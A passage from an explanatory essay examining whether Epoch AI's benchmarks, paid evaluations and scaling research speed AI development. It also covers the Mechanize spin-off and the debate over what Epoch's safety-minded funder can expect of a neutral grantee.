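A human baseline helps the public judge whether a score of 25 percent is impressive. It helps engineers much less, since they mainly need to know which of two models is better. The baseline is therefore the hardest part of FrontierMath to criticize for speeding AI up. It may still have made the benchmark more useful for publicity, which helps a company attract customers and capital. OpenAI put its Tier 4 score near the top of the GPT-6 Astra announcement, which also quotes Epoch's Greg Burnham calling the moment the "end of one era, start of another."

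### Selling access to unsolved problems

Epoch owns its newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, outright. It released a pilot in January 2026, with support from Schmidt Sciences, and had expanded the collection to 50 unsolved problems by the end of July. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to anyone and uses the proceeds to pay mathematicians. Epoch says OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

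A verifier could in principle help a developer more than a list of answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, needs an automatic way to recognize success. But 50 problems are very few, and a model that rarely succeeds gets almost no rewards to learn from. Epoch AI guesses in *About FrontierMath* that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems cannot be solved.

Success has not required access to the verifiers, either. In August, Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving one of the problems, which was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another). A team of three people working with Anthropic's Claude found the solution, and Anthropic had not bought the verifiers.

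### Research on the limits to growth

Epoch's research on scaling may matter more to investors than to engineers. Companies plan data centers years ahead, and investors who expect electricity or training data to run out will hesitate to pay for them. A trusted outsider's finding that these limits are manageable could therefore lead them to invest much more. *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch, concluded that possible bottlenecks in compute, power and data could each probably be overcome. Epoch's economic model, GATE, can produce scenarios in which society reinvests more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI. If any of Epoch's work has a large effect on the pace of AI, it could plausibly be this research, because even a slight change in investors' confidence could change investment by more than a benchmark costs.

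But the leading companies already know most of what Epoch tries to find out about them. They run their own scaling experiments and negotiate their own power contracts. Epoch can tell them more about their rivals, for instance through its data center tracker. That might push a company that is behind to speed up, or reassure one that is ahead. Weaker developers probably learn more from Epoch. Its newsletter has explained the technical innovations in DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, though DeepSeek had already described them in its own report.

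Epoch's research does not always encourage investment, either, as its mistaken forecast of a slowdown shows. And the main trends began without it. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, before Epoch existed. By Epoch's estimate, test scores began improving faster around April 2024, about seven months before it announced FrontierMath. Growth might still have been slower without Epoch.

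### Who pays Epoch, and for what

Epoch AI does paid work for AI companies and for other clients. Its client list is incomplete and may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

| Client | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath, its data audit, and access to the open-problems verifiers |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, model evaluations, and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" |
| xAI | Model evaluations |
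| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in reinforcement learning |
| Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | Consultations |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities | A software engineering benchmark |

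Epoch asks six questions before it takes on a partner. It prefers organizations whose decisions affect the course of AI, especially governments, and projects that deepen its own understanding. It also asks whether it can publish the results, have full editorial independence, and learn from the partner. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidizing its clients.

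None of the six questions is about whether a project would help a company build stronger systems sooner. The preference for influential partners even favors the leading developers, whose decisions matter most. The rules are better at protecting Epoch's independence. xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and provided computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2 percent. Epoch also disclosed that technical faults had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

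Paid evaluations of this kind probably do little to speed AI up. A company can test its own model, so it is mainly paying Epoch for credibility and an expert interpretation of the results.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks will gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when its work will matter most. Epoch's funds are too small relative to the market for the purchases to have much effect on the pace of AI, but the holdings give it a financial interest in an industry whose prospects it forecasts. It has not published their size.

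### How much companies gain

Some commissioned work may also serve safety. Google DeepMind paid for the research behind "Rosetta Stone," the method underlying Epoch's capabilities index. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Epoch AI that the company was using the method to understand its internal models, and that this supported "a wide variety of decision-making." Shah's colleagues were also trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, which would give the company more time to prepare safeguards. Shah called this promising but did not yet know whether they would use it. His account is good evidence that a leading developer learned something useful from Epoch, but it does not show that safety gained more than development, because measuring an unreleased model's capabilities can inform both.

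Nobody has measured how much Epoch has accelerated AI. Both sides argue from what companies could do with its work, not from records of what they did. The gain for the leading developers is probably small, since they have their own data and can pay for their own tests. Even if FrontierMath saved OpenAI several months of work on a mathematics test, it would have sped up AI as a whole by much less, because a company also needs compute, data and new methods. It is harder to say how large the effect on investors could be.

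OpenAI could answer part of the question by publishing how often it ran FrontierMath on unreleased models and whether the results changed any decision about training. Epoch could require this disclosure in its next contract.

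## What a safety funder can expect of a neutral grantee

In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced that they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu, who had also co-founded Epoch, became its chief executive. Many people in AI safety were angry because Epoch's main funder had classed its grants to Epoch as spending on the risks of AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." The argument soon widened to what a donor worried about AI can ask of an organization that takes no position on whether AI progress is good.

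### From measuring AI to training it

Mechanize builds training environments for reinforcement learning and sells them to "the leading AI labs." Each environment gives a model a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, and an automatic grader scores the result to supply the reward. One engineer builds a task in about a week and spends most of that time making the grader fair and hard to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026).

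A benchmark has much the same parts, so the founders' experience at Epoch was useful to the new business despite the change from nonprofit to startup. The market was also growing quickly. In Epoch's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

Mechanize said in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* that confidentiality agreements prevented it from naming its customers. An acquaintance of one of its investors thought Mechanize sold mostly to Anthropic.

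In April 2026 the company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Its investors include Nat Friedman, who had also paid for the FrontierMath pilot. The next month it released a test in which a coding agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, as 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) reported.

By August Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

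The Google deal makes it hard to maintain that Mechanize was too small to matter. Some of the founders' defenders had said so when the founders left Epoch, because most companies with such ambitions fail. The sum under discussion was about 30 times everything Coefficient Giving has given Epoch. But it is a poor measure of how much Mechanize sped up AI as a whole. Google wanted to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and a company can pay a great deal to catch up without advancing the state of the art. The three founders might also have built the same business if they had never worked at Epoch.

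### What Epoch's director believes

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed and said he would not join Mechanize. But that same month he posted a summary of his views on AI, which added to the critics' unease.

Sevilla put the chance that AI will be bad for humans on balance at 15 percent. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover and worried more about concentrated power and "gradual disempowerment," in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over economic and political roles. He expected nearly full automation of society by about 2045, opposed export controls, and wrote that "on net" he supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner.

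A 15 percent chance of a bad outcome is high for someone who wants to go faster. Sevilla explained that for some of his older relatives, it could matter a great deal whether an AI-driven boom came in 10 years or in 20. He also said he would not wait a century to cut the risk from 15 percent to 1 percent, though he would seriously consider it if the wait cut the risk a hundredfold. He did not think anyone faced such a choice, or that he should make it alone.

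This is a disagreement about values as well as facts. In the hypothetical deal, nearly everyone alive today would miss the benefits of advanced AI, while the lower risk would mostly benefit people not yet born. A donor who gives future generations equal weight would probably accept the delay. Sevilla gives more weight to people alive now, as most people probably do.

Sevilla said these views were not Epoch's and that his staff held a range of opinions. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He noted that *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, two of the best-known warnings of rapid AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work even though he disagreed with both.

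Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what motivates Sevilla. Nanda thought Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster), though he had other motives too. In Nanda's view, Sevilla disagrees with other safety advocates mainly about facts, such as which dangers are most likely. Habryka replied that reducing existential risk was not among Sevilla's main reasons for running Epoch. He pointed to Sevilla's statement that he would not endanger his family and the current generation for a small reduction in the long-term risk.

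Sevilla's statements partly support both positions, since he takes some AI risks seriously but would not accept a long delay to reduce them. Another participant suggested that Sevilla may simply think it is good for people to be well informed about something as important as AI, without a more specific plan for how this reduces risk. That account fits Epoch's published policy better than the other two.

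### What neutrality commits Epoch to

Sevilla's June 2025 essay *What is Epoch AI?* explains how Epoch's mission of improving society's understanding of AI guides its choice of projects and partners. Epoch says on its funding page that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that the organization is "decidedly neutral." It accepts that some of its projects may speed AI up and others may slow it down, as long as their main purpose is to inform the public.

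Epoch also does not lobby or recommend policies, but it does describe what a policy would do. For example, it might estimate how many developers a legal limit on training compute would cover, and note that lawmakers would have to raise the limit over time to keep that number small.

Under this policy, Epoch treats some acceleration of AI as an acceptable side effect of informing people. A donor who has read the policy cannot reasonably expect Epoch to drop a valuable study because an AI company might profit from the results.

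A grantee's motives matter less if accurate information tends to make AI safer no matter who produces it. In that case, a safety funder can buy good measurements from people who do not share its fears, much as an insurer can use weather data from a meteorologist who has no interest in insurance. Motives matter more when the funder cannot specify the work in advance. Under general support, Epoch decides which questions to study, which clients to accept, and whether to publish a result that would help developers more than anyone else.

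### What the donors were owed

The critics' basic complaint was that safety money had given the founders of Mechanize skills, knowledge and a reputation, which they were now using against the donors' aims. One critic compared them to a lawyer who trains for years at an environmental group and then takes a lucrative job with a timber company. Governments often restrict what officials may do for a period after they leave, partly to keep them from even appearing to exploit their former position.

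Barnett rejected the charge. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had never mentioned slowing AI down. He also thought it absurd that a past donor's views should bind a former employee forever. A critic objected that "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use, but nobody in the exchange showed that Mechanize had taken anything from Epoch.

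Barnett had already left Epoch when the founders announced the company, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so," as Dyos reported. During that time they had a stake in a business that could gain from what they learned at Epoch. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, and a rule requiring staff to step back from relevant work once they start a company would mostly resolve it.

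Epoch does not appear to have misled its donors. Its founding aims were to support AI strategy and improve forecasts, and no one appears to have identified a promise that it broke. Its researchers had publicly doubted the usual arguments for AI risk in podcasts and posts. Barnett had been especially open about his doubts, and in January 2025 Sevilla called slowing AI development a mistake. A funder that cared about these views could have asked about them.

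On the other hand, Epoch had raised money and recruited staff on an effective altruism forum, where many people see AI as a grave danger. Readers there could easily have assumed that Epoch shared their goals, and it seems to have done little to correct them.

Some critics asked whether Epoch should return unspent money if its views had changed since it raised the funds. In February 2023 Epoch was seeking money to last until September 2025, and Open Philanthropy made its $6.9 million grant two months later. So when Sevilla published his views, Epoch may well have been spending money from 2023.

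Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much was left. Epoch spent about $2.9 million in 2024. At that rate, it would have spent about $7.4 million from mid-2022 to the end of 2024. By then, according to Epoch's dates, Open Philanthropy had awarded it $13.2 million. That leaves nearly $6 million, before counting other income, although Open Philanthropy may not yet have paid out the full amount awarded.

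The case for a refund is weak, though the sum was large enough to make the question worth asking. The donors had paid for research on AI trends, and Epoch kept producing it. Its director's opinions changed more than its work did. A refund would make more sense if Epoch had stopped measuring AI and begun campaigning against regulation. The funder could also have asked for its money back, and there is no sign that it did.

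The critics' best argument, made by Chris Leong, concerns future grants more than past ones. Leong pointed out that a forecasting group needs people with different views to guard against bias, and that outsiders must feel able to share information with it. If skeptics of AI risk use what they learn there to start companies that speed AI up, funders will be tempted to hire only people who agree with them, and safety researchers will share less, both of which would make the forecasts worse.

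A funder cannot easily prevent this. It could ask grantees to bar staff from working on AI capabilities for a year after they leave, but that would put off the skeptics a neutral group needs. It would also do little about skills, which staff would still have after any waiting period. A narrower rule against taking unpublished data or confidential information would do the organization much less harm.

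### What the funder did

A funder that gives general support can still ask for regular reports and a policy on conflicts of interest, pay in installments, and refuse to renew. Open Philanthropy's public pages on the Epoch grants mention no such conditions. It published no page for the April 2025 grant or any later one, so its grant records do not show how it viewed the departures.

The record of payments is more informative. Epoch dates an $8.5 million grant to April 2025, the month Mechanize was announced, but the funder may have decided on the grant before learning about Mechanize. The next two grants, in March and July 2026, were for specific purposes: a data center tracker and a computing budget. This could be a sign of caution, but both are also natural things to fund separately.

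In October 2026 Coefficient Giving returned to general support with its largest grant to Epoch yet. By then Sevilla's views had been public for 18 months, and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind for about two months. Since April 2025 the funder has given Epoch about $26 million, roughly twice what it gave before then. It evidently concluded that Epoch's research was worth the risk of losing more staff to AI companies. It may have obtained private assurances first, but if so, other donors cannot tell what they were.

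Coefficient Giving could instead fund more projects one at a time. It would then have more control over which research it supported, and could decline to fund work that seemed likely to help developers. But Epoch would be less free to investigate a surprising trend, and readers would have more reason to suspect that the funder had picked the questions to suit its views.

### The board

The funder also has personal ties to Epoch's board. In January 2026 Epoch AI listed four board members: Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Davidson and Cotra have both worked at Open Philanthropy, which supplies nearly all of Epoch's listed donations.

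This is reassuring for a safety funder. Davidson and Cotra have both spent years studying how advanced AI might arrive, and they know the subject well enough to challenge Epoch's director. They can provide oversight that a grant agreement cannot, for instance by questioning a proposed contract with an AI company. But as board members they owe their loyalty to Epoch and its mission, which does not include slowing AI down.

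The same ties look worse to anyone worried about Epoch's independence. Epoch's list gives no appointment dates, so readers can't tell whether either member still worked for the funder after joining the board. That matters because a current employee of the main donor has a much stronger conflict of interest than a former one. Epoch AI discloses its donors, clients and investments on its funding page, but the page has no rule on when board members must withdraw from a decision. Publishing a short rule would take little effort and would answer most of the concern.

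At least one result suggests that these ties have not protected the funder's own work from criticism. Epoch's data on algorithmic progress showed that Cotra's 2020 estimate, made at Open Philanthropy, was far too low.

### The charge that the money spreads fear

Other critics think the funder worries too much about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors. She says these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, and that Open Philanthropy is "by far" the largest. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

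The criticism continued after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, which puts Coefficient Giving at the center of a donor network that has spent $5.9 billion. That is several times Weiss-Blatt's figure for AI risk, so presumably much of it went to other causes.

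These critics have a reasonable point about concentrated funding. When one donor funds advocates, researchers and the people who supply both with data, agreement among them may be less independent than it looks. Epoch is one of these grantees, though it does no advocacy. But the source of a study's funding is not evidence that its findings are wrong, and nobody appears to have shown that the funder's money slanted any of Epoch's findings.

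If Open Philanthropy's money had pushed Epoch toward alarm, Epoch's mistakes should tend to overestimate the speed of AI progress. Its forecast of a slowdown in late 2025 underestimated it. An organization trying to spread fear would also be unlikely to choose a director who supports faster development and opposes export controls. The departures that angered safety advocates may have made Epoch more credible to people who think the risks are exaggerated, since they showed that it had not hired only people worried about AI risk.

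The funder could more easily influence which questions Epoch studies than what answers it gives. Coefficient Giving paid for the data center tracker, for example, and a different donor might have paid for a study of how AI helps patients or small businesses. Even if each study were accurate, the public would still learn more about AI's growth than about its benefits.
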